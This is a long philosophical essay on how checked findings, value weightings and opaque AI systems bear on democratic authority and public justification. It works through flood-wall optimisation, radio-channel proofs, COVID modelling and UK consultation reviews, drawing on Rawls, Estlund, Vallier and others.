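Suppose the flood town's survey is accurate and residents have checked the certificate for the plan to build 2 kilometres of river wall and 6 of sea wall. Nobody doubts that the plan protects 3,600 homes, or that no other plan within the limits protects more. At the council meeting, a district nurse says it is the wrong plan. Many people who live by the river are too old or ill to get out in time, whereas people by the sea could drive away. She thinks a riverside home should count three times as much as a seaside one.

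### Two best plans for one town

The nurse accepts every fact in the original problem. She changes only what the town is trying to maximise. A kilometre of river wall protects 300 homes, which she counts as 900, so her total (in hundreds) is 9x + 5y instead of 3x + 5y. The limits on space, steel and money stay the same. The AI system now proposes 4 kilometres of river wall and 3 of sea wall, with a new certificate:

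- 1.5 times the space limit: 1.5x ≤ 6
- 2.5 times the money limit: 7.5x + 5y ≤ 45
- the sum: 9x + 5y ≤ 51

The new plan scores 9 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 51, so no plan can do better by the nurse's measure.

| | 2 km river wall, 6 km sea wall | 4 km river wall, 3 km sea wall |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside homes protected | 600 | 1,200 |
| Seaside homes protected | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| All homes, counted equally | 3,600 | 2,700 |
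| All homes, riverside counted triple | 4,800 | 5,100 |

Both certificates are valid, so checking them again will not help the council choose. The priorities also affect how the minister is judged. When every home counted equally, the minister looked negligent for failing to buy another 1,000 tonnes of steel. The nurse's plan uses only half the steel the town can already buy, so by her measure the minister did no harm.

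The AI system can make the argument easier to have by trying other weights. Because £1 million protects 250 homes by the sea and 100 by the river, the original plan is best if a riverside home counts for less than 2.5 seaside homes, and the nurse's plan is best if it counts for more. The councillors therefore only have to decide whether the weight is above or below 2.5.

Research on past floods might show that riverside residents are three times as likely to drown, which would give the nurse's figure a basis in measurement. But that figure would be the right weight only for a town that wanted to minimise deaths. A family by the sea with an uninsured house could accept the drowning figures and still reject the weight.

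If the council had asked only for "the best plan", the system would still have had to use some weight, and counting every home equally is as much a choice as counting some of them triple. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls it "values laundering" when AI systems settle such trade-offs without people, which makes a choice look like a calculation. It recommends using AI to show who would gain and lose under each option. The figure of 2.5 is useful in this way because it helps the council see what it is deciding.

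### How sure is sure enough

Priorities also matter when people agree on what they want but are unsure of the facts. Suppose a forecasting system gives a 20 per cent chance that the river will flood tomorrow. Over many years, the river has flooded after about one in five of the system's 20 per cent forecasts. The mayor must decide tonight whether to evacuate.

She thinks that failing to evacuate before a flood would be nine times as bad as evacuating for nothing, so she gives these mistakes costs of 9 and 1. If she evacuates, there is an 80 per cent chance that no flood comes, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If she waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that a flood comes, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. She should evacuate because the expected cost is lower.

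The mayor of the next town has a hospital full of patients who might die on the road, and he remembers that people ignored the last warning because the one before it was a false alarm. He puts the cost of a false alarm at 2 and the cost of a missed flood at 3. For him, evacuating has an expected cost of 1.6 and waiting only 0.6, so he should wait. In general, a person who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should act when the probability is greater than

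C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

This gives a threshold of 10 per cent for the first mayor and 40 per cent for the second. They believe the same forecast and are both being reasonable. Using the formula also involves a less obvious choice, since it adds up everyone's losses as if it didn't matter who bore them. A false alarm costs hourly-paid workers a day's wages, while a missed flood is worst for people in basement flats.

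Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that this risk makes moral judgements part of science itself. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Scientists often rely on conventional cut-offs, such as a 5 per cent risk of error, but Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

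One objection is that scientists can report the probability and leave the decision to the mayor. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 per cent has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20 per cent. This reply isn't very convincing, because a forecaster can also say how unsure she is of that figure. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) concedes that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

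Heather Douglas, who revived the subject in 2000, showed that the judgements begin before anyone reports a probability. In one of her examples, pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which slides showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while not counting them makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one.

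This affects even the radio regulator. Its proof leaves almost no room for inductive risk, but the list of interfering transmitters comes from engineers' predictions. If the engineers list every pair with at least a 20 per cent chance of spoiling each other's reception, four hundred transmitters may not fit into thirty channels. If they list only pairs with at least a 40 per cent chance, all four hundred may fit. The owner of the closed station could accept the proof and still ask who chose 20 per cent, and whether they considered how it would affect her.

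### Being right and being in charge

Even if the nurse is right about the weight, and anyone who thought about it for long enough would agree with her, she is still not entitled to hire a contractor and start building. To infer that she is would be the expert/boss fallacy. Estlund (2007) explains more fully in *Democratic Authority* what the inference lacks.

He begins with medicine. A doctor's right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent, even though medicine seems an obvious case for letting the people who know best decide. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis.

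Estlund still asks whether reasonable people could accept the justification for power, but here he says more about whose objections count. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. But a mistaken view can still qualify, so proving an objector wrong about the weight would not be enough to dismiss her objection.

The flood certificate passes this test because no sensible person could reject its arithmetic. A sensible person could reject the nurse's weighting, or the choice to count every home equally, so neither passes. Verification therefore rules out reasonable objections to the plan's arithmetic, but not to how it weights homes.

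Even an AI system that was unusually wise about values would face the same difficulty. Palfrey thinks that AI cannot make such choices because what it does best is recognise patterns. That may underestimate AI, since a system could perhaps predict quite well which weight the residents would choose after a month of discussion. But the residents could still reasonably doubt its prediction. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund worries about the biases of educated people, and so objects to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give them extra votes. The same worry applies to a system that learned from text that came disproportionately from some groups.

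Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. Within limits, a verdict binds people even when it is wrong. If a jury acquits a man and his neighbour has a film that proves his guilt, she still may not imprison him herself. In the same way, if the council votes for the original plan after a proper debate, the nurse should accept the decision even if she was right.

However, Estlund thinks that a vote's authority depends on more than fairness, since a coin toss would also be fair. In his view, democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to produce better decisions than chance would. A council therefore has a strong reason to use checked findings. If it regularly ignored them, it would lose part of its claim to the nurse's obedience.

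*Estlund on Epistocracy* maintains that Estlund's argument doesn't block every argument for giving experts more power. It offers another reason for caution, that the available options may depend on who is choosing. For instance, residents might willingly sell their land for a wall they had voted for, but sue an appointed expert over an identical one.

### Ends for citizens, means for experts

Christiano's division of labour, in which citizens choose the aims of policy and others work out the means, seems to fit this situation. The residents would choose the weight and the AI system would find the plan. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), which is critical of the idea, gives his reason for it, which is that an ordinary citizen is competent to think about what government should aim at but would have to become an expert in economics, sociology and political science to know the best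 means.

The means chosen to reach a goal can do good or harm of their own, though. An interest rate that brings down inflation also helps savers and hurts borrowers. Suppose the last 2 kilometres of sea wall would bury the beach where people launch their boats. Residents who voted to protect as many homes as possible did not vote to lose the beach, and perhaps nobody thought to mention it.

They can add it to the problem as a new limit, y ≤ 4. The best plan is then 4 kilometres of sea wall and 3⅓ of river wall, which protects 3,000 homes. Keeping the beach would leave 600 more homes unprotected. Residents can't sensibly decide whether the beach is worth that until someone has done the experts' work of calculating the figure. The division of labour can work here if citizens and experts go back and forth several times, but it works badly if citizens state their aims only once.

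People's aims are usually too vague to calculate with, which is a harder problem. "Protect the town from flooding" leaves open whether to count homes or people, whether a caravan is a home, and whether to include houses not yet built. An official who writes the specification has to answer these questions, and the answers can change the plan. For example, if more than three-fifths of the seaside homes stood empty in winter, counting only occupied homes would make the nurse's plan the best one, even if every occupied home had the same weight and no one at the council meeting had mentioned old people by the river.

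*La democrazia non è un algoritmo di ottimizzazione*, published in the Italian newspaper Il Riformista, gives the example of an algorithm planning a region's health services. It might concentrate them in a few large hospitals, which would improve the indicators it was given but lengthen journeys for people in small towns. The algorithm might have carried out its instructions exactly. The political decision was the choice of indicators, which probably looked technical at the time.

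Christiano's idea still works if elected representatives approve the specification itself, in public, before anyone looks for the best plan. They would need help understanding what each line does. They could ask for the best plan under several versions of the specification, and spend their time on the lines that change the plan.

### Following the science

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British ministers often said they were following the science. Much of that science came from computer models of how the virus would spread. In the best-known report, published on 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow it. Isolating the sick and shielding the old would roughly halve the deaths but still leave intensive care units with several times more patients than they could treat.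 The team concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which meant reducing contact across the whole population. A week later the government told everyone to stay at home.

The estimates of deaths and patients were findings, but they depended on assumptions, such as that about 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. The figure of 510,000 also assumed that people would not change their behaviour voluntarily, which the team thought unlikely. Nobody could check that figure afterwards, because the country took action against the epidemic.

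Calling suppression the only viable strategy was partly a choice. It meant assuming that the country must not let its hospitals turn away most of the critically ill, and that it could bear the consequences of preventing this. Most people would probably have agreed. But the model did not include lost schooling, loneliness or failed businesses, and the team stated that it had not considered ethics or economics. Ministers had to consider both, and could use the slogan to avoid saying how they had done so.

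The difference became easier to see that autumn. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers listed measures to consider introducing at once, including a short national lockdown. The next day the prime minister announced milder ones, such as closing pubs at ten o'clock. Critics complained that the government had stopped following the science. Like the slogan, the complaint treated the trade-off between slowing the virus and protecting jobs as something scientists had settled. But the advisers' estimates of how far each measure would slow the virus could not show how many jobs that was worth. The ministers could fairly be criticised for the trade-off they made, and for not stating it plainly.

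Even if a proof checker had confirmed every number in the March report, the ministers would have faced the same choices.

### Counting duties and calling them unnecessary

In a more recent British case, ministers announced on 26 March 2026 that they would use AI "to identify existing disproportionate reporting and consultation duties", according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026). Acts of Parliament and other legislation impose these duties, which require the government to publish a report or ask for people's views before it acts. The UK government's *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, a press release from the same day, reported that a pilot had found 131 consultation requirements in ten pieces of legislation.

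Whether a clause obliges a minister to consult somebody is mostly a factual question, which a lawyer can check by reading the clause. Whether the duty is disproportionate can't be checked that way, because the word has no definite meaning without an aim. Il Riformista asks what the duty would be disproportionate to, and suggests public spending, companies' time or the protection of citizens.

The government's answers to members of Parliament distinguish identifying requirements from deciding which to remove, though not consistently. In *Public Consultation* (2026), reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister was asked what criteria the AI would use to decide which requirements to remove. He replied that it only identifies them and that ministers decide. Asked how many of the 131 were unnecessary, he gave no number and said their value was a matter for ministers and Parliament.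 Parallel Parliament also reports that five days later the Attorney General, Lord Hermer, said he expected departments to use the tool to identify disproportionate duties. But on 1 June, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), he said that the tool "does not indicate whether the duties are useful, or unnecessary."

By September the tool had found about 7,000 consultation duties. The UK government's *'Box-ticking' consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* gave this figure in an announcement about cutting needless consultations, so a reader could easily suppose that AI had found 7,000 needless ones. In *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter to all ministers, three senior UK ministers wrote of "thousands of unnecessary" requirements. They proposed to repeal each by default and keep them only by exception.

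This is a decision about inductive risk, because ministers could wrongly keep a useless duty or wrongly repeal a useful one. By making repeal the starting point, they have judged that keeping a useless duty is usually worse. They have some evidence for this, since the government says that repeated consultations delayed the addition of folic acid to flour for seven years. Campaigners weigh the mistakes differently. Spotlight on Corruption's *The government's plans for consultations could threaten public trust in politics* (2026) points out that 72 per cent of people feel powerless to influence decisions that affect them, and argues for fairer access to government. Ministers and campaigners could agree on the facts about all 7,000 clauses and still disagree about most of the repeals.

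The government also uses AI on new legislation. The Cabinet Office says, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), that officials mostly use it to "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts", and that a human drafter remains responsible for each one. Practice varies, and the Treasury told Parliament in April that it does not use AI to draft legislation. If an AI system finds that two clauses contradict each other, anyone can confirm it. But if it comments that a clause is too burdensome, the drafter needs to ask what aim that judgement depends on, and whether ministers share it.

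To their credit, the ministers don't claim that a machine made their decision. Their letter says that elected officials should ultimately make such choices, and Estlund would agree. The remaining danger is that people will trust an unchecked adjective because it appears with a checked number.

### When only one choice is reasonable

Findings do sometimes settle a decision. If a forecast gives a 99 per cent chance that the riverside will flood tonight, a mayor should wait only if she thinks a needless evacuation is more than 99 times as bad as failing to evacuate before a flood. No sensible person thinks that, so a council debate about values would only delay the evacuation.

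A proof can sometimes show that a disagreement about priorities doesn't affect which plan is best. Suppose the councillors argue about whether a riverside home should count for 1, 1.5 or 2 seaside homes. The original certificate shows that 2 kilometres of river wall and 6 of sea wall is the best plan when the weight is 1. When the weight is 2.5, a plan's score is 7.5x + 5y, which is 2.5 times the left side of the money limit and so can't exceed 45. The original plan scores exactly 45. Each plan's score rises in a straight line as the weight rises, so a plan that is unbeaten at both 1 and 2.5 is also unbeaten at every weight in between. Two short certificates cover every weight the councillors have proposed, so they can choose this plan without agreeing on a weight.

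One option can also be at least as good as another on every measure being compared, and better on one. Suppose a councillor wants to pay an expensive contractor £18 million for 4 kilometres of river wall and 2 of sea wall. The nurse's plan costs the same and protects the same riverside homes, plus 500 more by the sea. The councillor would need some other reason to prefer his plan, such as wanting to employ a local firm, and he would have to state it.

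A finding leaves one reasonable choice when the same option is best for every aim a reasonable person might have, and the specification has not left out a better option. Both conditions are easier to assert than to establish. In 2020, some people argued that a short early lockdown would save jobs as well as lives by preventing a longer one later. If they were right, ministers faced no real trade-off that September. But this was a prediction about the economy as well as the virus, and nobody could confirm it at the time.

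Another risk is that whoever announces that only one choice is reasonable is also deciding, without saying so, whose views count as reasonable. Officials can guard against this by publishing the finding and inviting opponents to name an aim that would favour a different option. AI systems could help the opponents look for one. If nobody can name such an aim without appealing to something like racial superiority, the claim that only one choice is reasonable is probably true.

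Somebody must still have the power to act on a confirmed finding. Estlund's *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) explains that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. For the flood forecast at 99 per cent, the answer might be a law that lets the mayor order an evacuation in an emergency. The forecast makes it unreasonable for her not to use her power, but it doesn't give that power to the forecaster.

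The radio regulator's proof shows only that the four hundred transmitters cannot all operate on thirty channels without interference. If closing any one of nine other stations would also have solved the problem, the regulator still has to tell the owner of the closed station why it chose hers.

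## Which reasons a state owes its citizens

Suppose the regulator tells the owner that closing any one of ten stations would have solved the problem, and that it chose hers because it had the fewest listeners. She can check the audience figures and argue that a station in a remote valley should not have to compete with one in the capital. But if she asks why any station had to close, the regulator can only answer that a reliable check confirmed that one did. Whether that is a good enough reason to force her off the air depends on which reasons a state owes the people it coerces.

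### Rawls and public justification

Many liberal philosophers think that a state may coerce people only if it has reasons suitable for all of them. They call this requirement public justification, and its leading advocate was the American philosopher John Rawls. He argued that people who reason freely and well will keep disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life, because the evidence is complicated, the concepts are vague and people weigh the same considerations differently. If a government relied on one group's deepest convictions, it would force everyone else to live by beliefs they could reasonably reject. Rawls concluded that citizens should use political power over one another only when they sincerely believe the others could reasonably accept their reasons.

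The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a general principle that covers most later versions. A coercive law is justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A person can have such a reason even if nobody has presented it to her.

Rawls thought political principles should be acceptable to others, not simply true. He wrote in *Public Reason Revisited* that "the zeal to embody the whole truth in politics" conflicts with the kind of reasoning that belongs with democratic citizenship. His view depends on disagreement having causes other than prejudice and bad reasoning. If those were the only causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* points out, it would be hard to see why principles should have to be acceptable to others as well as true.

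The radio finding is unusual because, once the broadcasters have run the proof, none of them can reasonably still think that the regulator's list of interfering stations leaves room for everybody. So Rawls's main ground for demanding more than correctness doesn't apply to the finding, though it does apply to the choice of station. Anyone who thinks the state also owes the owner an explanation of the finding needs a different ground, such as respect for her or the public's need to supervise officials.

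Rawls also said that, for factual claims, citizens may rely on common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial", but not on elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. Badano and Bonotti (2020), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, observe that he left it unclear whether such theories are excluded because they are elaborate or because people dispute them. The difference matters for the radio proof, which has several million steps but which nobody disputes.

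Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016), in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, object that Rawls never explained when science is uncontroversial, or why citizens should leave controversial science out of public reasoning. They also think a society's basic principles should not depend on "tremendously elaborate or complex" reasoning. If that rule applied to the regulator, the regulator could not appeal to the steps of the proof. But it could appeal to the check, because the reasoning behind the check is short. A sound checker rejects invalid proofs, and several independently written checkers have accepted this one, so it is almost certainly valid.

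Rawls applied his test only to constitutions and basic questions of justice, so he might not have required a separate public justification for closing one radio station. Jonathan Quong, who also applies the test to ordinary laws, would be more demanding. But a general rule letting the state coerce people based on findings nobody can explain would probably be important enough for Rawls's test to apply.

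### Intelligible, accessible and shareable

Theorists after Rawls disagreed about what makes a reason suitable for everyone. Kevin Vallier clarified the dispute by separating reasons from evaluative standards. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Evaluative standards are the norms people use to judge whether someone is justified in holding a reason, such as the rules of arithmetic, the methods of science or the teachings of a church. He distinguished three requirements:

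- A reason is **intelligible** if members of the public regard it as justified for the person who holds it, according to her own evaluative standards.
- It is **accessible** if they all regard it as justified for her according to common evaluative standards.
- It is **shareable** if they regard it as justified for every member of the public, including her, according to common standards.

Suppose a resident opposes building work on Sundays because his scripture forbids it. His atheist neighbour can see that this follows from his beliefs, so the reason is intelligible, but it is not accessible because she doesn't accept scripture as a standard. A councillor who opposes the sea wall because she thinks the contractor will probably overspend has an accessible reason. Others may judge the risk differently, but they can see that she has looked at the evidence and made no obvious mistake. Her reason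 is shareable if everyone who looked at the same evidence would agree with her.

Vallier uses "justified" to mean only that the person has made no gross error. Badano and Bonotti suggest ignoring a counterexample or forgetting an important value as examples. They also argue that common standards have to be fairly abstract. If people had to agree on exactly how to weigh every piece of evidence, they would always reach the same conclusions, and an accessible reason would be the same as a shareable one.

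### The explanation and the check

A government might defend a plan by explaining why it works or by saying that a reliable check confirms it works. For the flood walls, the explanation is that a sea wall protects more homes for the money, and the check is the certificate.

The verdicts below assume that citizens have taken reasonable trouble to inform themselves, and that somebody knows the explanation.

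| | "This is why the plan works" | "A reliable check confirms that the plan works" |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | Yes. Other people can see that the explanation supports the plan by the engineer's own standards. | Yes. Even a neighbour who distrusts computers can see that someone with grounds for trusting the checker has a reason to rely on it. |
| Accessible | Yes, if citizens could learn to follow it. They share the standards of arithmetic and engineering, and can see that she has made no gross error. | Yes, if citizens can test the checker. Common standards of logic and evidence show why it rejects bad answers, and nobody needs to know why the plan works. |
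| Shareable | Yes, if it depends only on arithmetic and agreed facts. No, if it depends on a prediction about which experts disagree. | Yes, for a proof that anyone can run. Usually no, for a record of past forecasts, because people can reasonably disagree about whether it applies to the next case. |

The check meets each standard at least as well as the explanation does. It may do better when the explanation is difficult, since many more people could learn how a proof checker works than could follow an advanced argument in radio engineering. In the radio case nobody has the explanation, so it can't meet any of the standards.

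Forecasts do worse because scientists share standards other than accuracy. Badano and Bonotti take their list from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought a good theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new research. An opaque hurricane model may be very accurate and still add little to meteorologists' understanding of hurricanes. One meteorologist might rely on it because of its record, while another gives more weight to consistency with known physics. Both have accessible reasons, but not ones the other must adopt.

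Neither the explanation nor the check fully justifies the flood plan. The council must also claim that the town should protect as many homes as possible, counting each one equally. The district nurse could find this aim reasonable and still reject it, so it is accessible but not shareable. If the council could act only on shareable reasons, it could not build either set of walls, however well everyone understood the engineering. Vallier, Badano and Bonotti all reject shareability partly because almost no law would meet that standard.

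The check can also protect a justification from the objection that a better alternative undercuts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an anti-poverty programme that everyone supports on grounds of justice until they learn that other programmes would reduce poverty more. The flood certificate shows that no alternative within the limits protects more homes, which an ordinary explanation of the plan's benefits would not show.

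### Checkers and priests

"A reliable check confirms it" and "the Pope says so" both offer a source as the reason to believe something. Vallier has argued that religious testimony can be accessible, because theologians give arguments meant to rely on reason alone for the reliability of sources such as the Bible or the Pope. If citizens may rely on a checker that they have grounds to trust, it may seem unfair to stop them from relying on a church.

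Badano and Bonotti answer that people must share standards and also agree about where those standards apply. Many agnostics accept logical analysis in mathematics but deny that it can establish anything about God. So the arguments for the Pope's reliability rely on standards that citizens don't share on that subject. By contrast, hardly anyone denies that logic applies to radio channels. A sceptic can also test whether the checker rejects a faulty proof, but believers and unbelievers have no comparable test of the Pope that both would accept.

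Their answer also limits the use of AI. Suppose the council asked an AI system how much more a riverside home should count than a seaside one, and the system's makers showed that it agreed with a panel of moral philosophers 98 per cent of the time. The council still could not justify the weight to residents by saying that a reliable source had confirmed it. People have no common way of testing whether a source is reliable about morality, and some residents would reject the panel's authority, just as some would reject the Pope's.

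### How well informed should we imagine citizens to be?

If a law needed reasons that every citizen now accepts, nearly every law would fail. People reject good reasons because they are tired, stubborn or badly informed. Most theorists therefore ask which reasons citizens would have if they were better informed and reasoned more carefully, an approach called idealisation. The degree of idealisation greatly affects whether conclusions that nobody understands can count as such reasons.

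In the most radical version, citizens have perfect reasoning and all the relevant information, so any finite proof is accessible to them. A radio proof with five million steps would take a real person about forty years of full-time work at a step a minute, but an ideal citizen could read it all. She would then know that every step was valid, but she might not understand why the result held. If we also gave her unlimited insight, she would find whatever explanation there was.

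This makes the requirement too easy to meet. A government could claim that its citizens had sufficient reason to endorse any correct policy, even if it kept the proof secret, because they would agree if they were perfectly informed. Public justification would then require little more than being right, which Rawls thought was not enough. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff has objected that it is patronising to coerce people on the basis of what an idealised version of them would accept, and that real people may have no reason to care what their idealised selves think.

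Vallier, in *In Defense of Idealization in Public Reason*, proposes a more moderate version, in which the standards of information and reasoning must come from the present commitments of most members of the public. Theorists must not attribute to people reasons that are too far from what they believe. He also excludes information that people could not have collected. Newton, for example, had no reason to accept a conclusion that depended on Einstein's physics.

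Badano and Bonotti think that specialist science can pass this test. A history teacher may not be able to follow a climate model, but with normal abilities she could have studied climate science instead of history. It is enough that she could have learned, without becoming a researcher, to follow how researchers apply their methods and to recognise gross errors. They call such reasons accessible "in principle" and think this is the best we can expect in a society where people specialise.

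The history teacher could have learned climate science from people who understand it, but nobody could have taught her why the four hundred transmitters don't fit. In some cases, this kind of difficulty may be permanent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque to humans in principle, not only in practice, at least in core aspects of how they work. Even so, a conclusion from such a system may turn out to have a simple explanation.

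Moderate idealisation credits citizens only with what a human being could have learned. That excludes an explanation of the radio finding but includes an understanding of the check, because the history teacher could have learned in a few weekends how proof checkers work. A theorist could accept the finding if citizens needed only some accessible reason to believe it, but would have to reject it if they needed an accessible explanation. I find nothing in Vallier's definition that favours requiring an explanation.

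Governments may also be tempted to let AI do the idealising, by asking a system which reasons citizens would accept if they had a month to study the question and treating the answer as their consent. Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) examines existing methods of summarising what groups of people think, from opinion polls to language models that write statements on a group's behalf. Every method depends on its designers' choices about what counts as representative, and Revel and Pénigaud think designers should state these choices openly. In their view, there is no exact collective will for a machine to discover, so its output should guide people's discussions and not bind them. Such a system might help the regulator learn which explanations people would want, but a prediction that the owner would accept a reason does not mean that she has accepted it.

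### One reason for everybody or one each

Another dispute is whether all citizens must accept a law for the same reason. Consensus theorists say that citizens must at least judge reasons by common standards. Convergence theorists allow each person her own reason and her own standards, as long as the reason is intelligible to the others. They compare laws to trade, where two people can both gain from an exchange even if each finds the other's reasons strange.

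Convergence makes it easier to justify a law based on a finding that nobody can explain. One broadcaster may accept the channel plan because he ran the proof, another because she trusts the university that ran it, and a third because he would accept almost any plan that stopped the jamming. They don't have to agree on whether machine-checked proofs are a good basis for government.

However, convergence also gives each person her own grounds for objecting. Suppose a broadcaster's religion teaches that nobody may command another person without being able to explain the command fully. This objection is intelligible, and if it defeats the plan, the plan is not justified to everyone. Critics of convergence say that hardly any law could survive so many possible objections. Gerald Gaus, its best-known defender, replied that people should compare a law with having no law. Without a channel plan,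 the religious broadcaster's programmes would be jammed too, so he probably has sufficient reason to accept one he dislikes. This reply is convincing for radio interference, but it would be less so if a council wanted to close a village school because of an unexplained finding, since the village might be happy with no change.

On the accessibility standard, the broadcaster's religious teaching doesn't count. But many secular people also think officials should not use force for reasons they can't fully explain, and they can support this view with common values such as respect and accountability. Their objection is accessible, and so is the reply that refusing to act on a checked finding would leave everyone with bad reception. Rawls expected citizens to reach such stand-offs regularly and thought they should then vote. It therefore seems that a parliament should openly settle whether the state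 may act on checked but unexplained findings, and that the theory of public justification can't settle this for it.

Quong also worries that convergence allows people to offer one another reasons they don't believe themselves. AI makes this easier to do on a large scale. A ministry could ask a language model to write a different argument for each voter, based on what it knew about her beliefs. Each argument might even be sound by that voter's standards. But if the ministry's own reason was that a checker had accepted the plan, none of the voters would know why their government had acted. Rawls's requirement of sincerity rules out both this and inventing an explanation for the owner of the radio station.

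### Algorithmic rule and the cost of understanding it

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher applied some of these ideas to computers, writing about the threat of "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He was concerned with systems that collect and organise the information officials rely on, and that limit how people can respond. He argued, roughly, that such systems are opaque, that opacity prevents people from understanding decisions and taking part in them, and that a government's decisions are not legitimate without understanding and participation. He took the last step from theories such as Estlund's, which hold that people must be able to accept the justification of the procedures that govern them.

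Bartek Chomanski replied that the last step is too strong, since most voters already understand little of what their governments do. He preferred to say that a lack of understanding and informed participation is a reason to think a decision is less legitimate, and that officials would have to outweigh that reason.

But he also argued that being able to understand a system in principle is not enough. He imagined a city that must consult its residents before changing a law, but holds the meeting somewhere they can reach only by helicopter. Everyone has the right to attend, but few can afford to. Learning to understand an algorithm also takes money and time, and governments often use algorithms to make decisions about the people who have the least of both. This is a serious problem for Badano and Bonotti, because the possibility of studying statistics does very little for a single mother whose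 benefits have stopped.

Checking can reduce the burden to a modest one, since the owner of the radio station needs only a few hours and perhaps some help to run the proof. She would still need help to understand the specification, which officials should provide. Chomanski raised a further difficulty about a popular kind of explanation, which tells people what change in their circumstances would have altered a decision. People need technical knowledge to tell whether such explanations are accurate, so they still face a demand for understanding. Proof checkers may also require technical knowledge, but a citizen has to learn about a checker only once to use it for channel plans, flood walls and bus timetables, whereas she would need a new explanation for each.

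In his other argument, which concerns officials, Chomanski imagined a queen who judges criminal cases with the help of a sage. The sage never gives reasons, but independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts are more accurate when she takes the sage's advice, and more accurate still when she always defers to it. He thought we should welcome both improvements, and concluded that governments may sometimes use opaque systems because of the good they do. Danaher himself had allowed that algorithms might be acceptable for choosing which taxpayers to audit.

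The story is less persuasive as a defence of democratic government. A queen doesn't owe her authority to the people she judges, so it is easy to overlook their loss of control. The auditors also have only a track record as evidence, which can't show that a particular defendant's verdict is correct.

### Reasons that fit the case

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari start from Christiano's principle of publicity, which holds that citizens must be able to see that the state treats them as equals. They take this to mean that decisions by officials and courts should serve the democratic lawmaker's aims and rest on reasons that connect them to those aims and to the facts of the case. It also means, in their view, that the public should be able to find out and assess those reasons.

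In their clearest example, the police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports cars are often caught speeding. They argue that machine learning usually yields the second kind of reason, since it classifies people by their resemblance to others. They add that these systems are opaque in several ways and often make mistakes a human would not expect.

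The finding about the transmitters is like the measured speed, because it connects the regulator's rule against interference to the facts about these stations in a way anyone can confirm. The choice of which station to close might still be like the sports car. If an AI system had recommended closing the owner's station because it resembled others that had gone out of business, the regulator would be treating her according to a statistical pattern, and a sound proof about the transmitters would not justify that.

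Reuben Binns reached a similar position in 2018 by applying Rawls's idea to people such as loan applicants. An applicant may disagree with the bank about whether a correlation is good evidence and whether it is fair to use. Binns argued that those who use such systems should be able to justify the outputs by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept. A proof checker can meet the standard of evidence, but the regulator has to meet the standard of fairness itself, for example by defending its use of audience figures.

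Beckman and colleagues would allow governments to use machine learning if officials have public reasons for introducing it and if the appeal process gives reasons and is not itself automated. So public justification can apply to the decision to use a system instead of to each of its outputs. A parliament might, for instance, let regulators act on a proof when several independently written programs have accepted it and officials have published the specification. Citizens can understand and judge that rule even if they never understand the proofs.

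### Officials' minds are opaque too

Some philosophers think all these demands are unfair to machines. According to Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), John Zerilli and colleagues suggested in 2019 that there may be a double standard, because people ask algorithms for detailed explanations that human decision-makers sometimes can't give. A judge, for example, may not know what moved her, and nobody can inspect her brain to find out.

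Evidence suggests that a judge's own account of a decision may be wrong. Chomanski cites a review of research on judges' decisions, including a study of bail hearings. In that study, the judges mentioned many considerations, such as a defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If their stated reasons were not the real ones, defendants who relied on those reasons were no better informed than people assessed by an algorithm.

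The usual reply is that people can question a human official. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) contrasts AI systems with bureaucratic decisions, which are complex but comprehensible to humans, so there is some prospect of correcting unfair ones. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds that someone who asks why a bank rejected her credit card application wants a justification, not a list of causes. A judge can give a justification without knowing what happened in her own brain. Her written reasons matter even if she was really following the prosecutor, because a higher court can decide whether they support the ruling, and the next defendant with similar ties to the community can demand the same treatment.

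Jocelyn Maclure develops this reply in more detail. He thinks comparing one human mind with one neural network is a mistake, because human officials reason within institutions. Colleagues question them, rules require them to record their reasons, and courts can overrule them. Democracies built these institutions partly because individual minds are unreliable. Maclure concludes that the limits of human reasoning don't excuse organisations from justifying what their algorithms decide.

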